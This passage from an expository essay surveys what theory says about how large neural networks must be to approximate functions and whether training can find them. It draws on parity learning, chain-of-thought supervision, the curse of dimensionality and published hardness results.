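A natural reply to all the negative results is that a laptop is also a finite automaton, and few people consider this a serious limit on what laptops can do. A brain presumably also has finitely many distinguishable states, and people extend their memory with paper much as an agent does with files.

Strobl and colleagues discuss a related objection, that theorists could fix a maximum input length because real inputs always have one. They answer that this would erase the distinctions the theory is meant to draw, since a finite automaton can handle any finite set of strings. They add that practical limits keep growing, and that some predictions already hold for short inputs. For example, transformers fail to learn whether strings of 2 to 50 bits contain an odd or even number of 1s. However, their survey also lists a softmax transformer that computes this function,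 so the failure may have more to do with training than with what transformers can represent.

The laptop reply is convincing against the claim that a finite automaton cannot be superintelligent, but less convincing as a defence of a particular model's abilities. An addition program on a laptop works unchanged with more memory, and typically stops with an error if memory runs out. Li and Wang's transformer also works unchanged with a longer window, apart from its position encoding. A trained model may not work unchanged with a longer window, and if its summary leaves out a necessary detail, it may give a wrong answer without warning.

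An experiment could test whether memory or the error rate is the main limit on long tasks. It would give one model tasks with easy steps that require it to remember more than its context window can hold, and vary only how the system handles old text, such as by summarizing it or saving it to an external memory. If memory is the main limit, accuracy should collapse once the necessary information no longer fits into a summary, and an external memory should restore it. If accuracy falls steadily with the number of steps with every method, the main limit is the error rate. A system that makes an average of one uncorrected error in 10,000 steps has a 37% chance of completing 10,000 steps correctly, but only about a 0.005% chance of completing 100,000. More memory would not help such a system unless it used the memory to find and correct its mistakes.

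## How large the network must be

The universality theorems set no limit on how large a network must be, and a longer context window doesn't help if the network is too large to build. The size needed depends on the target function. If we know only that the function has no steep slopes, the size guaranteed to be enough is astronomical. If a fairly short computation produces the function, a network not much larger than that computation is enough.

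### The curse of dimensionality

Suppose a function f has d inputs between 0 and 1 and never changes by more than the largest change in any input. The lookup-table construction described earlier approximates f to within 0.1 if each input's range is cut into ten, but this takes 10ᵈ cells, or 10¹⁰⁰ for a hundred inputs. Storing the value at the centre of each cell, rather than at a corner, allows cells twice as wide, but a hundred inputs still need 5¹⁰⁰ cells, or about 10⁷⁰. The mathematician Richard Bellman called this exponential growth the curse of dimensionality.

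No method can approximate every function with bounded slope without the network's size growing exponentially with the number of inputs, d. Dividing each input's range into four gives 4ᵈ cells. A function can be built by placing on each cell a small pyramid that is 0 at the cell's edges and either +1/8 or −1/8 at its centre. Every choice of signs gives a function with bounded slope, so there are 2^(4ᵈ) of them. Any two differ by 1/4 at some centre, so no network can be within 0.1 of both. A network that can approximate all of them this closely needs different weights for each one, so its weights must hold at least 4ᵈ bits in total. For 100 inputs, that is more than 10⁶⁰ bits.

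Smoother functions need fewer weights, but the number still grows exponentially with d. *Error bounds for approximations with deep ReLU networks* (Yarotsky, 2016) proved that about (1/ε)^(d/r) weights, times a logarithmic factor, are enough to approximate every function with r bounded derivatives to within ε. Bounded slope is the case r = 1, which gives 10ᵈ again for an error of 0.1. Ronald DeVore and colleagues had shown in 1989 that no method can improve on this rate if its weights change continuously as the target function changes.

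Networks need not meet that condition. Even with one hidden layer, a tiny change in the target can make the best weights jump, as Yarotsky notes in *Quantified advantage of discontinuous weight selection in approximations with deep neural networks* (2017). Without the condition, his lower bound drops to about (1/ε)^(d/(2r)) weights. Very deep networks reach this rate for functions of bounded slope, according to *Error bounds for deep ReLU networks using the Kolmogorov--Arnold superposition theorem* (2019). For 100 inputs and an error of 0.1, the exponent falls from 100 to 50. But the count of pyramids still applies, so each of the fewer weights must store far more digits.

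All these bounds are for the hardest function in a class, so most functions of practical interest may need much smaller networks. *Deep Network with Approximation Error Being Reciprocal of Width to Power* (2020) notes that DeVore's result is a worst-case bound of this kind.

### Shannon's count

Claude Shannon published a similar argument for functions of bits in 1949. There are 2ⁿ strings of n bits, and a yes-or-no function can answer each of them either way, so there are 2^(2ⁿ) functions. A circuit with s two-input gates has 16 possible types for each gate, and each gate takes its inputs from the n bits and the other gates. There are therefore at most

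[16(s + n)²]ˢ

such circuits. For n = 100, there are about 2^(1.27 × 10³⁰) functions, but at most 2^(1.14 × 10³⁰) circuits with 6 × 10²⁷ gates. Those circuits compute fewer than one in 2^(10²⁹) of the functions. A slightly sharper count shows that most functions of n bits need about 2ⁿ/n gates, or roughly 10²⁸ for n = 100. Slightly more than 2ⁿ/n gates are enough for any function, so for most functions nothing is much better than a lookup table.

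The same reasoning applies to today's language models. A model with 10¹³ bits of weights can compute at most 2^(10¹³) functions, however its developers train it. There are more yes-or-no functions of 44 bits than that, and 44 bits is less than three tokens of text. Such a model therefore cannot compute the vast majority of functions of three tokens, but it is still useful. The functions people care about are evidently not typical, so Shannon's count is no evidence that any particular one of them needs a large network.

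### Barron's theorem

Barron (1993), in *Universal Approximation Bounds for Superpositions of a Sigmoidal Function*, identified a large class of functions for which the error shrinks at the same rate in any number of dimensions. Write f as a sum of waves, multiply the amplitude of each wave by its frequency, and add up the results to get a number C. If C is finite and the inputs lie within distance r of the origin, then for every m there is a network F with one hidden layer of m sigmoidal units such that

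average of (F(x) − f(x))² ≤ (2rC)²/m

The average can be over any probability distribution of inputs in that region, but the theorem does not bound the largest error.

The dimension d does not appear in the rate because the proof builds the network by random sampling. The function f is a mixture of waves, and each wave is a mixture of steps that sigmoidal units can imitate, so f is an average over infinitely many units, plus a constant. Barron draws m of these units at random and averages them. The expected squared error is the variance of the units divided by m, however many units there were to choose from, just as a poll of 1,000 people is about as accurate for a large country as for a small one. At least one sample must have an error no larger than the expected error, and that sample gives the network.

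For example, the bell-shaped function e^(−|x|²/2) of 100 inputs has C just under 10. With r = 1, a network needs at most 40,000 units to approximate it with a mean squared error of 0.01. Barron also proved that no method that combines a fixed list of m functions, such as the terms of a polynomial, can guarantee a squared error below the order of (1/m)^(2/d) for this class. With 100 inputs, such a method needs about 2⁵⁰ times as many terms to halve the error, while a network needs only twice as many units. The network needs fewer because its units can be adjusted to fit the target function.

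The bound can still depend on the number of inputs through C, as Barron acknowledged. Multiplying functions multiplies their amplitudes, so if f is a product of 100 functions, each of a different input and with amplitudes that add up to 2, the amplitudes of f add up to 2¹⁰⁰. C is then typically of a similar size, and the bound contains C². For most functions of bits, C must be exponentially large, because otherwise small networks would get nearly all their values right, which a counting argument like Shannon's rules out. Whether Barron's theorem guarantees that a small network is enough therefore depends on how large C is, and nobody knows how large it is for intelligent behaviour.

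### What depth can save

Barron's networks have one hidden layer. For some functions, more layers save an enormous number of units. The standard example starts from the tent map, which rises from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to ½ and falls back to 0 as x goes from ½ to 1. Two ReLU units compute it on that interval:

g(x) = 2·ReLU(x) − 4·ReLU(x − ½)

Applying g to its own output produces two tents. As x goes from 0 to ½, g(x) covers the whole range from 0 to 1, so g(g(x)) traces a complete tent, and it traces another as x goes from ½ to 1. Each further copy of g doubles the number of tents, so k layers of two units produce a sawtooth with 2ᵏ straight pieces.

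Matus Telgarsky used this sawtooth in *Representation Benefits of Deep Feedforward Networks* (2015). A single layer can only add functions made of straight pieces, and the sum has at most as many pieces as those functions have in total. A network with more layers can also feed one function into another, which can multiply their numbers of pieces. The table gives the units needed for a sawtooth with 2³⁰ pieces if every layer has the same width.

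| Hidden layers | Units per layer | Total units |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,073,741,824 | 1,073,741,824 |
| 2 | 32,768 | 65,536 |
| 3 | 1,024 | 3,072 |
| 5 | 64 | 320 |
| 10 | 8 | 80 |
| 30 | 2 | 60 |

These figures exceed the minimum by at most one unit per layer, because a layer of m units multiplies the number of pieces by at most m + 1. Most of the reduction in units comes from the first few extra layers.

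A shallow network needs very many units even to approximate the sawtooth. If it only has to classify 2³⁰ evenly spaced points as the top or bottom of a tooth, a single layer of 134 million units still gets at least a sixth of them wrong, by Telgarsky's bound. The general theorem, as Zhao states it, is that for every L, some network with depth and size of order L² computes a function that no network of depth L with up to 2ᴸ units can approximate. Ronen Eldan and Ohad Shamir proved that, for some functions of many inputs, two-layer networks need exponentially more units than three-layer networks.

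The sawtooth is an extreme case, though. Its slope is 2³⁰, so changing x by one part in a billion can turn a 0 into a 1. *Deep Neural Variation Spaces* (2026) measures complexity by the size of the weights rather than the number of units, and finds that the sawtooth's complexity then grows exponentially with k at any depth, so depth helps little or not at all by this measure.

But depth also helps with gentle functions. Write gₛ for the tent map applied s times. Yarotsky showed that

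x − g₁(x)/4 − g₂(x)/16 − … − gₘ(x)/4ᵐ

is exactly the zigzag that joins points on the curve x² at 2ᵐ + 1 evenly spaced places. At x = 0.3, the first three sawteeth are 0.6, 0.8 and 0.4, and the formula gives 0.09375 instead of 0.09. With m = 10, a network of ten layers and 30 units has an error of at most 2.4 × 10⁻⁷, for which a single layer needs more than 700 units. Here the steep sawteeth have tiny coefficients, so the result is not steep. Because a product is a combination of squares, deep networks can also multiply cheaply, and so carry out any short calculation built from sums and products.

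### From a program to a network

A more general conversion starts from a Turing machine that runs for T steps. The contents of its tape after each step form one row of a grid, with later steps lower down. Each square records its symbol and, if the head is there, the machine's state. For the adding machine from the first section, this takes four bits, one for the symbol and three to indicate either one of the five states or the absence of the head. The head moves one square at a time, so each square depends only on the square directly above it and that square's two neighbours. The same small block of gates, with twelve input bits from those three squares and four output bits, can therefore compute every square in the grid.

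In T steps the head can visit at most T + 1 squares, so the grid has on the order of T² squares and the circuit has on the order of T² gates. A network can replace each gate exactly. For bits x and y,

NOT x = 1 − x

x AND y = ReLU(x + y − 1)

and every other gate is a combination of these. Because the outputs are exactly 0 or 1, no errors build up, however many layers there are. The network handles inputs of one length, like the circuit it copies.

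Kratsios, Zvigelsky and Hart (2025), in *Quantifying The Limits of AI Reasoning*, prove a general version for circuits that also do arithmetic or compare numbers. For a machine that runs T steps, they state sizes of both T log T and T² log T units, and describe the result as roughly quadratic. Poggio (2025), in *Efficient Turing Computability, Compositionally Sparse DAGs, and Neural Approximation*, gives the classical result of T log T for the circuit. For T = 10¹⁵, T log₂ T is about 5 × 10¹⁶, while T² is 10³⁰, so a network of polynomial size can still be too large to build.

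Kratsios, Zvigelsky and Hart conclude that "no reasoning task lies beyond the reach of neural networks". This is true if the network can be any size. For functions with no short computation, they use a network that works as a lookup table and call its size "wildly infeasible" in the worst case.

*Algorithmic Foundations of Deep Learning* (Kratsios, Brugiapaglia and colleagues, 2026) extends the idea to real numbers. It compares the square root of x with a typical Brownian path, the jagged graph of a random motion. The two are about equally rough by the usual mathematical measure, so for an error of ε the classical theory gives a network size of order 1/ε² units for both. But the square root has a short recipe, and the paper's theory gives only about 1/ε units for it. For an error of 0.001, that is on the order of a thousand units instead of a million.

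The gap is much larger in their shortest-path example. The task is to calculate the shortest distance between every pair of k towns from the lengths of all the roads between them. With 20 towns there are 190 roads, so a grid with ten divisions per input has 10¹⁹⁰ cells. A standard algorithm takes each town in turn and checks whether going through it shortens any trip. This takes about 20³ = 8,000 comparisons, and a ReLU network can do each one exactly with a single extra unit, using the same method as the narrow networks described earlier.

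For circuits that mix multiplication with absolute values and maxima, the 2026 theorem's bound includes a factor that grows exponentially with the circuit's depth, so it is of little use for long calculations. The version for bits avoids this factor, so it is the better guide for long programs. The theorem also leaves out the precision of the weights and the training time.

Conversely, a computer can run a network in a number of steps roughly proportional to its number of weights, so every feasible network is also a feasible program. Networks and programs are therefore nearly equivalent in terms of what can exist at a practical size.

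### Whether compositional sparsity explains too much

In *Why and When Can Deep -- but Not Shallow -- Networks Avoid the Curse* (2016), Tomaso Poggio and colleagues offer an influential explanation of why real tasks with thousands of inputs escape the curse of dimensionality. They propose that the functions in these tasks are compositions of simple parts, each with only a few inputs. For example, the product of eight numbers is a tree of seven pairwise products. For d inputs and an error of ε, a deep network that copies such a tree needs on the order of d/ε² weights, while a network with one hidden layer may need (1/ε)ᵈ. With eight inputs and an error of 0.1, that is about 800 weights against 100 million, ignoring constant factors.

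Poggio's group first conjectured that the wiring of the human cortex imposes this structure on tasks. The group has since replaced that conjecture with a theorem. *A Theory of Deep Learning Must Include Compositional Sparsity* (Danhofer, D'Ascenzo and colleagues, 2025) proves that every efficiently computable function is compositionally sparse, meaning that it is a composition of polynomially many parts, each with at most a small, fixed number of inputs. The proof turns a program that computes the function into a circuit, and the parts are the circuit's gates.

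The theorem is so broad that practical exceptions are hard to find. *Comprehensive OOS Evaluation of Predictive Algorithms with Statistical Decision Theory* (2024) proposes the path of a mass under the gravity of several others as an exception, on the grounds that the path depends on all the masses at once. But the force on each mass is the sum of the separate pulls of the other masses, and a computer can calculate the path in small steps. With ten masses, each step needs only 45 pairwise forces. As long as an efficient simulation is accurate enough, the function it computes is compositionally sparse.

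A good cipher is also compositionally sparse, because computers encrypt messages efficiently, but its designers intend that nobody can work out the secret function from examples. Danhofer and colleagues accept that compositional sparsity does not make a function learnable. It therefore explains why a small network exists for any task that a computer can do efficiently, but it can't explain why networks learn to recognise faces and not to break ciphers. For functions of bits, being compositionally sparse means nearly the same as having a small circuit.

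A more informative explanation would rule out some efficient programs, and Danhofer and colleagues discuss two candidates. The first is that real data vary in far fewer ways than there are input variables. If images with a million pixels varied in only five ways, a grid with ten divisions along each would need 100,000 cells, plus a network to find the five coordinates. The second is that the answer depends on only a few weighted sums of the inputs. Either could be false for a particular task, whereas compositional sparsity holds for every task with an efficient program.

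### Whether superintelligence has a feasible program

The theorems in this section support the claim that if a feasible program can produce superintelligent behaviour, so can a feasible network. Evidence that such a program exists has to come from elsewhere.

The brain is the best evidence of how large a network must be for human-level ability. It has very roughly 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ synapses, the connections between neurons, and a neuron fires perhaps once a second on average. If a few arithmetic operations can reproduce the effect of each signal that crosses a synapse, then a network with about 10¹⁵ weights, running a few times 10¹⁵ operations a second, could do what a brain does. A supercomputer that performs 10¹⁸ operations a second is fast enough to run it. The estimate is an upper bound, since a different design might need far less, but it depends on the assumption about synapses. If the chemistry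 inside each neuron also matters, the bound could be thousands of times higher or more. Even then, it would be far below the 10⁶⁰ bits that the pyramids require.

The simulated institute described earlier extends this estimate beyond human level. Its thousand researchers, working for a century, would use about 3 × 10²⁷ synaptic signals per question. At one operation per signal, the same supercomputer would need about a hundred years, and a thousand such machines would need five weeks. This amount of computation is large but not astronomical, and the estimate assumes no improvement on the brain's design.

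To be feasible, the institute would have to be a network that reuses the same weights at every step, as a recurrent network or a model with a chain of thought does. A feedforward network that laid out the whole century of thought in successive layers would need at least 10²⁷ units, close to the 10²⁸ gates needed for a typical function of 100 bits.

Existing systems provide more direct evidence, but only in some domains. A Claude model of feasible size found the core of an algorithm that refutes the Exponential Time Hypothesis. Superintelligence requires such results across very many domains, including those where nobody can check an answer quickly. No known theorem rules out a feasible program that could achieve this. Playing chess perfectly on arbitrarily large boards provably takes exponential time, but a superintelligence only has to play better than people.

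## Whether training can find the network

A network of feasible size is useful only if training can find its weights. Theorists often study this with a puzzle in which someone secretly chooses some of the positions in a string of d bits. A string's label is +1 if it has an even number of ones in the hidden positions and −1 if it has an odd number. The learner sees random strings with their labels and must predict the labels of new strings.

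A small network can represent the right answer. If the hidden positions have weight 1 and the others have weight 0, each unit receives the number of ones in the hidden positions. The label alternates between +1 and −1 as that number grows, so its graph is a zigzag. The construction used earlier for x² reproduces this zigzag with at most d + 1 ReLU units, or at most 51 for 50 bits.

A few examples also contain enough information. With three bits, the unknowns are h₁, h₂ and h₃, each equal to 1 if its position is hidden and 0 if not. If 010 has the odd label, h₂ must be 1. If 110 is also odd, then h₁ + h₂ is odd, so h₁ is 0. If 011 is even, then h₂ + h₃ is even, so h₃ is 1. Every example gives an equation like these, and a computer can solve them together by elimination, as in school algebra. The Alignment Forum post *the subset parity learning problem much more than you wanted* explains that,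 for d bits, 2d examples are almost always enough and the time grows roughly as d³. For 50 bits, that means 100 examples and on the order of 125,000 operations.

Gradient descent does far worse. In *Failures of Gradient-Based Deep Learning*, Shalev-Shwartz, Shamir and Shammah (2017) trained networks with one hidden layer of 10d ReLU units, more than enough to represent any hidden parity. Accuracy fell as d grew, and at around 30 bits the networks did no better than guessing after a reasonable training time.

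### Why the gradient hardly depends on the hidden subset

Suppose a network has found every hidden position except one. The missing bit is 1 in half of all strings, so the network is right exactly half the time, the same as guessing. Training works by small improvements, but here getting close to the correct answer doesn't improve the score.

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues turned this into a theorem. For a hidden subset S, let h_S(x) be the label of the string x. The proof has four steps:

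1. For two different subsets S and T, the product h_S(x)·h_T(x) is itself a parity, over the positions that belong to exactly one of them. It is +1 and −1 equally often, so its average is zero. The 2ᵈ parities are therefore uncorrelated, like perpendicular axes in a space of very many dimensions.
2. Let p(x) be the network's output, and g(x) the rate at which the output changes as one weight increases. If the error is the average of ½(p(x) − h_S(x))², its slope with respect to that weight is the average of p(x)g(x) minus the average of h_S(x)g(x). Only the second average depends on S.
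3. That second average is the length of g's shadow on the axis h_S. By Pythagoras' theorem, the squares of the shadows on all 2ᵈ axes add up to at most the average of g(x)². The mean square over all subsets is therefore at most that average divided by 2ᵈ.
4. Adding up over all the weights, the variance of the gradient across subsets is at most G²/2ᵈ, where G² is the average squared length of the gradient of the network's output.

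For 50 bits, 2⁻⁵⁰ is about 10⁻¹⁵. The hidden subset typically changes the gradient by the square root of the variance, or about 3 × 10⁻⁸ times G. In practice, training estimates the gradient from a batch of examples. With a batch of a million, the estimate has a random error of around G/1,000, which is about 30,000 times larger than the change due to the hidden subset.

The bound holds for every architecture, so making the network wider or deeper does not help. Until training picks up a signal, the weights follow almost the same path whichever subset is hidden. The Alignment Forum post compares this to hunting for treasure with a box that gives the correct answer, "warmer" or "colder", with probability 2⁻¹⁰⁰ and a random one otherwise.

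### Ways around the parity theorem

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues prove that gradient descent needs exponentially many steps by assuming that each gradient it receives has a small arbitrary error, which can be far below machine precision. Kim and Suzuki (2024), in *Transformers Provably Solve Parity Efficiently with Chain of Thought*, point out that the result holds only for certain adversarial errors, chosen to hide the signal. The random error of a batch, however, depends on the labels in the batch, so it contains information about the hidden subset.

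Emmanuel Abbe and Colin Sandon used this in *Poly-time universality and limitations of deep learning* (2020). They proved that gradient descent with small enough batches can learn parities in polynomial time if the starting weights are set carefully, which doesn't require knowing the subset. More generally, they proved that a suitably built network can learn by gradient descent anything that some efficient algorithm can learn from examples. Broadly, the starting weights encode the learning algorithm, and the gradient steps store the examples it learns from.

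This result is the learning counterpart of Turing completeness, and it has the same weakness. Whoever sets the starting weights must already have a learning algorithm for the task. For parity, that algorithm is Gaussian elimination, but nobody has one for superintelligence. The theorem also does not apply to the random starting weights that developers normally use.

Kim and Suzuki extended the negative result to finite sets of examples, for models that process each example separately. Oddly, the hardness guarantee is weaker for smaller datasets. With exponentially many examples, no polynomial number of gradient steps is enough. With polynomially many, the theorem rules out only some smaller polynomial number of steps, because different parities are correlated by chance in a small sample.

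None of these theorems limits what a trained network can do with a parity problem in its input. A language model trained on mathematics textbooks might solve such a problem by elimination from 100 labelled strings in its prompt. The Alignment Forum post makes this point because readers might take the theorem as a limit on language models' mathematical ability.

### Supervising the intermediate steps

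Parity becomes easy to learn if the training data include the intermediate steps. With four hidden bits, the steps are the parity of the first two, the parity of the last two, and the parity of those two results. Wies, Levine and Shashua (2022), in *Sub-Task Decomposition Enables Learning in Sequence to Sequence Tasks*, proved that a recurrent network trained on such steps learns any hidden parity with a polynomial number of examples and gradient updates. During training, the network receives the correct results of all earlier steps as input, which is called teacher forcing, but at test time it uses its own results.

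The steps help because each one has few possible answers. For 50 bits there are about 10¹⁵ possible subsets, but each step combines just two earlier values, chosen from fewer than 5,000 pairs. Kim and Suzuki calculated the gradient for a one-layer transformer that learns this way. For d bits, the gradient signal is of the order of 1/d² for the two correct positions, or 1/2,500 for 50 bits, and smaller for all the others. With suitable settings, one gradient update is enough to learn the whole task.

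However, that transformer has much of the solution built in. Its attention depends only on positions, and its feedforward part is a fixed function that turns the average of two bits into their parity. Training only has to determine which positions to combine.

Experiments with more ordinary networks agree with the theory. Wies and colleagues trained a transformer the size of BERT-base, a widely used language model from 2018. It easily learned hidden parities of 32 bits when it saw the steps, but learned nothing in over two million updates without them. *Ceiling of a Task* (2026) compares several ways to train small transformers on parity:

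| Training method | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Final answer only | 66% for 8 bits, 50% for longer strings |
| Final answer only, with filler tokens in place of steps | 66% for 8 bits, 50% for longer strings |
| Steps written out as a chain of thought | 100% for every length from 8 to 256 bits |
| The same models with their chain erased at test time | 49% to 51% |
| Intermediate targets during training, but no written chain | solved in 15 of 18 runs |

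The filler tokens gave the network extra computation but no extra guidance, and they made no difference. The models in the last row show that a network can compute the answer without outputting intermediate steps, but that training finds the right weights only if it has intermediate targets.

Training can also remove the steps later. *Transformers Provably Learn to Internalize Chain-of-Thought* (2026) proves that a transformer can learn hidden parities in stages that gradually shorten the chain until the model gives the answer directly. *Learning through Internalization* (2026) proves a similar result for a simplified one-layer transformer. The final networks do what end-to-end training failed to achieve, so suitable weights existed and the difficulty was finding them.

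### Learning any efficient computation from worked steps

Wies and colleagues extended their theorem from parity to every function in P, using the output of each gate in the function's circuit as an intermediate step. Malach (2023), in *Auto-Regressive Next-Token Predictors are Universal Learners*, showed that even a linear model that predicts one token at a time can approximate any function that a Turing machine computes efficiently, if it trains on suitable chains of thought. Malach proposed measuring a task's difficulty by the number of intermediate tokens it requires, and attributed much of the power of language models to next-token training rather than to their architecture.

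In *A Theory of Learning with Autoregressive Chain of Thought*, Joshi, Vardi and colleagues (2025) proved that if the same rule produces every token, the number of examples needed to learn it does not depend on the chain's length. The adding machine from the first section illustrates why. Its eight-step calculation of 1 + 2 uses all six of its rules. A learner who saw the state, symbol and move at each step could copy the rules from that one example, whereas the answer alone would reveal almost nothing about them. Joshi and colleagues also describe a simple class of predictors that can represent any computation and be learned efficiently from chains.

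Real training data are messier because different people solve the same problem in different ways. *Learning to Think from Multiple Thinkers* (2026) tests the effect of this variation with hidden parities of 100 bits. When every example combined the hidden bits in the same order, the number of examples needed to reach 95% accuracy hardly depended on how many bits were hidden. When the order varied between examples, the number needed grew almost in proportion to the number of hidden bits, though learning was still much easier than without any intermediate steps.

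All these results assume that someone can supply the steps, which nobody can do for unsolved problems. The steps can also reveal a lot. For example, the intermediate results of encryption can reveal the secret key, which the coded messages are meant to protect.

Reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for correct answers and lets it find its own steps, can partly replace human examples. *How Reinforcement Learning After Next-Token Prediction Facilitates Learning* (2025) studies parity data in which most examples give only the answer and a few include the steps. Suppose a model trained on such data writes out the steps 1% of the time, always getting the right answer when it does, and guesses the rest of the time. If developers retrain it only on its correct responses, the odds that it writes out the steps double each round, because only half of its guesses are correct. After ten rounds,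 it writes out the steps 91% of the time.

The method fails if the model never produces a correct chain. If the model guesses each of 50 steps with an even chance of being right, the chance of a fully correct chain is about 10⁻¹⁵, so the model almost never receives a reward. *RL for Reasoning by Adaptively Revealing Rationales* (2025) describes this failure on a chain of linked parities and avoids it by revealing part of the solution. If the model sees the first 49 steps, it has an even chance of guessing the last one and can learn from the reward. The trainer then reveals fewer steps as the model improves. This again requires a worked solution, at least for the training problems.

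### What the hardness theorems assume

Several well-known theorems state that training is hard in general. Each of them considers some kind of worst case, and it matters which.

**Fitting a small network exactly.** A single threshold unit, such as the perceptron, is easy to fit whenever suitable weights exist. Avrim Blum and Ronald Rivest proved in 1988 that the problem becomes NP-complete with just two hidden threshold units and one output unit. Sutherland notes that finding the weights that minimize squared error is NP-hard even for one ReLU unit, though it is easy if a perfect fit exists. These are worst-case results for networks of fixed size, and real data may look nothing like the worst case. Developers usually avoid the problem by training a much larger network than the task requires. The fall of the Exponential Time Hypothesis does not affect these results, because NP-hardness does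 not depend on it.

**Cryptographic functions.** Oded Goldreich, Shafi Goldwasser and Silvio Micali showed in 1986 how to build functions that are fast to compute with a secret key but look random to anyone without it. If standard cryptographic assumptions hold, no efficient algorithm can learn to predict these functions from examples, even though a network of feasible size can compute them. This result is stronger than the parity theorem, since Gaussian elimination can learn parity. It also holds for typical keys, not just rare ones. It is a worst-case result only in its choice of function family, which cryptographers designed to have no pattern a learner could use.

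Sutherland points out that no learner can guarantee a given accuracy from a fixed number of examples for every yes-or-no function in a universal class, because a function that fits all the examples can still be wrong on the next input. This limit applies when the target function can be chosen after the number of examples is fixed. A learner that tries simpler functions first can still succeed, but the number of examples it needs depends on how complicated the target is.

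**Gaps between approximation and sampling.** Philipp Grohs and Felix Voigtlaender proved in 2021 that some functions are easy for networks to approximate but hard to reconstruct from sample values. A narrow spike shows how this can happen. With ten inputs between 0 and 1, the network

ReLU(1 − 20(|x₁ − c₁| + … + |x₁₀ − c₁₀|))

needs only 21 ReLU units. It outputs 1 at the point c and 0 outside a cell of width 0.1 around it. There are 10¹⁰ such cells, so a learner that has seen a billion points has missed at least 90% of them. If every value so far is 0, the learner cannot tell whether there is a spike in one of the other cells, so its largest error is at least ½ in one of the two cases. The worst case covers both the function and the input. For an average input, missing the spike hardly matters, because it adds less than 10⁻¹⁷ to the average error.

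Matthew Colbrook, Vegard Antun and Anders Hansen proved in 2022 that some well-behaved problems have accurate and stable networks that no algorithm can compute reliably. For any K above 2, there are problems for which no training algorithm finds a network correct to K digits with probability above ½. An algorithm can reach K − 1 digits on these problems, but it may need arbitrarily many training examples.

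The difficulty arises when a tiny change in the input can make the best answer jump. Suppose the task is to minimize |x₁| + |x₂| subject to a₁x₁ + a₂x₂ = 1, where a₁ and a₂ are positive. If a₁ is larger, the best answer sets x₂ to 0, and if a₂ is larger, it sets x₁ to 0. An algorithm that reads only finitely many digits of a₁ and a₂ cannot always tell which is larger, so the worst case is an input at or very near a tie. This is a concern when the exact answer matters, as in reconstructing a medical image from measurements. In many other tasks a near-tie is harmless, because both options are almost equally good.

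### Two partial guarantees for ordinary training

The best-known positive theory of ordinary training concerns very wide networks. In 2018 Arthur Jacot, Franck Gabriel and Clément Hongler introduced the neural tangent kernel, which describes how such networks learn. A wide enough network can fit its training data with a tiny change to each weight, because so many weights contribute. Over such small changes, the output is almost a straight-line function of the weights. If r is the list of errors on the training examples, then as training proceeds,

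rate of change of r = −K·r

K is a matrix whose entry for each pair of examples measures how much a training step that raises the output for one also raises it for the other. If the smallest eigenvalue λ of K is above zero, the errors shrink at least as fast as e^(−λt), where t is the training time. Gradient descent therefore fits the training data perfectly, whatever the labels are.

But K stays the same throughout training, so the network never learns new features of its inputs. Parity shows how severe this limitation is. After training on n examples, the network's output is a weighted sum of n functions that do not depend on the hidden subset. By the same Pythagorean argument as before, these functions can account for at most n/2ᵈ of a typical parity. With 50 bits and a million examples, that is about a billionth, so the network fits every training example but is only about as accurate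 as chance on new ones.

Zhao warns that such theorems may explain why training converges without explaining how networks learn features. Wei, Chen and Ma add in *Statistically Meaningful Approximation* that real networks often generalize much better than this theory can prove.

Wei, Chen and Ma set optimization aside and ask whether the data are sufficient. They call an approximation statistically meaningful if, with high probability, the network that best fits a limited number of examples is also accurate on new inputs from the same source. They measure fit with an error measure that favours networks whose answers survive small changes to all their weights.

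Under this definition, feedforward networks can learn any circuit from a number of examples that is polynomial in the circuit's size and grows only logarithmically with the network's width. Transformers can learn any Turing machine that runs for at most T steps from a number of examples that is polynomial in log T and in the machine's numbers of states and symbols. These results reach the fifth rung of Shalizi's ladder, where enough data single out a good network, but not the rungs about finding it. Wei and colleagues acknowledge that minimising their measure of error is computationally intractable, and that there is no rigorous theory of optimisation even for simple two-layer networks.

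Training provably fits the data when a network is very wide, but the trained network may not generalize. A robust network that fits the data well provably generalizes, though training may not find one. Neither theory explains why gradient descent succeeds as often as it does.

### The claim that learning human-like AI is intractable

van Rooij, Guest and colleagues (2024), in *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science*, go much further than the other hardness results. Their abstract states that creating systems with human-like or human-level cognition is "intrinsically computationally intractable", and that any AI systems built in the short run are "at best decoys".

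"Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science" imagines an engineer, Dr. Ingenia, who can draw as many examples as she likes of situations and the human behaviour that follows. Her task is to find a program of limited length that behaves appropriately slightly more often than chance. The margin over chance may shrink as situations get longer, but no faster than the inverse of some polynomial in their length.

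The proof starts from a problem that an earlier theorem showed to be intractable. Given a way to sample inputs with yes-or-no answers, the task is to tell whether a short, efficient program gets every answer right or no short program does noticeably better than guessing. One of the two is guaranteed to be true. If Dr. Ingenia had an efficient learning method, she could run it on the samples and test the resulting program on new ones. A program that clearly beat guessing would point to the first case, and repeated failure would point to the second. This would solve the intractable problem efficiently, so her method cannot exist.

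Guerzhoy (2024), in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible*, found the flaw in the argument. It holds only if Dr. Ingenia's method must work for every source of examples that a computer can sample efficiently, but she needs it to work only for human behaviour, which is highly structured. A record of human chess moves, for example, reflects the rules of chess. Her method could therefore succeed on human data and fail on the samples from the intractable problem.

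Guerzhoy shows that the same proof would imply that learning to classify ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, is intractable, although networks have done this since 2012. It would even imply this for learning to tell whether an image's average brightness is above the midpoint. The proof establishes that no efficient method learns every efficiently computable function, but theorists had known that since the 1980s.

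The theorem's low bar also counts against the stated conclusion. Van Rooij and colleagues require only performance slightly better than chance, and today's language models predict human text far better than that. This success cannot refute a theorem about what happens as situations grow without limit, but it is good evidence that human behaviour is not the kind of worst case the proof relies on.

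According to Guerzhoy, repairing the proof would require a precise definition of human-like behaviour and an account of the inductive biases of real learning methods, meaning their built-in preferences for some patterns over others. Guerzhoy also considers the possibility that some human behaviour is unlearnable, perhaps because people can carry out arbitrary algorithms. He replies that people usually need pen and paper to do this, and that learning may become easier if the data include what they write down. The results on parity support this reply. Guerzhoy does not claim to have proved that learning human-like AI is tractable.

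### What would settle the question for natural tasks

To prove that training must fail on some natural task, researchers would have to show that the task contains a problem such as a cipher or a hidden parity, and that the data do not reveal the intermediate steps. To prove that training succeeds, they would need an assumption about the data that they can check on real tasks and that guarantees success for ordinary networks with random starting weights. Neither kind of proof exists for anything as broad as language or scientific research.

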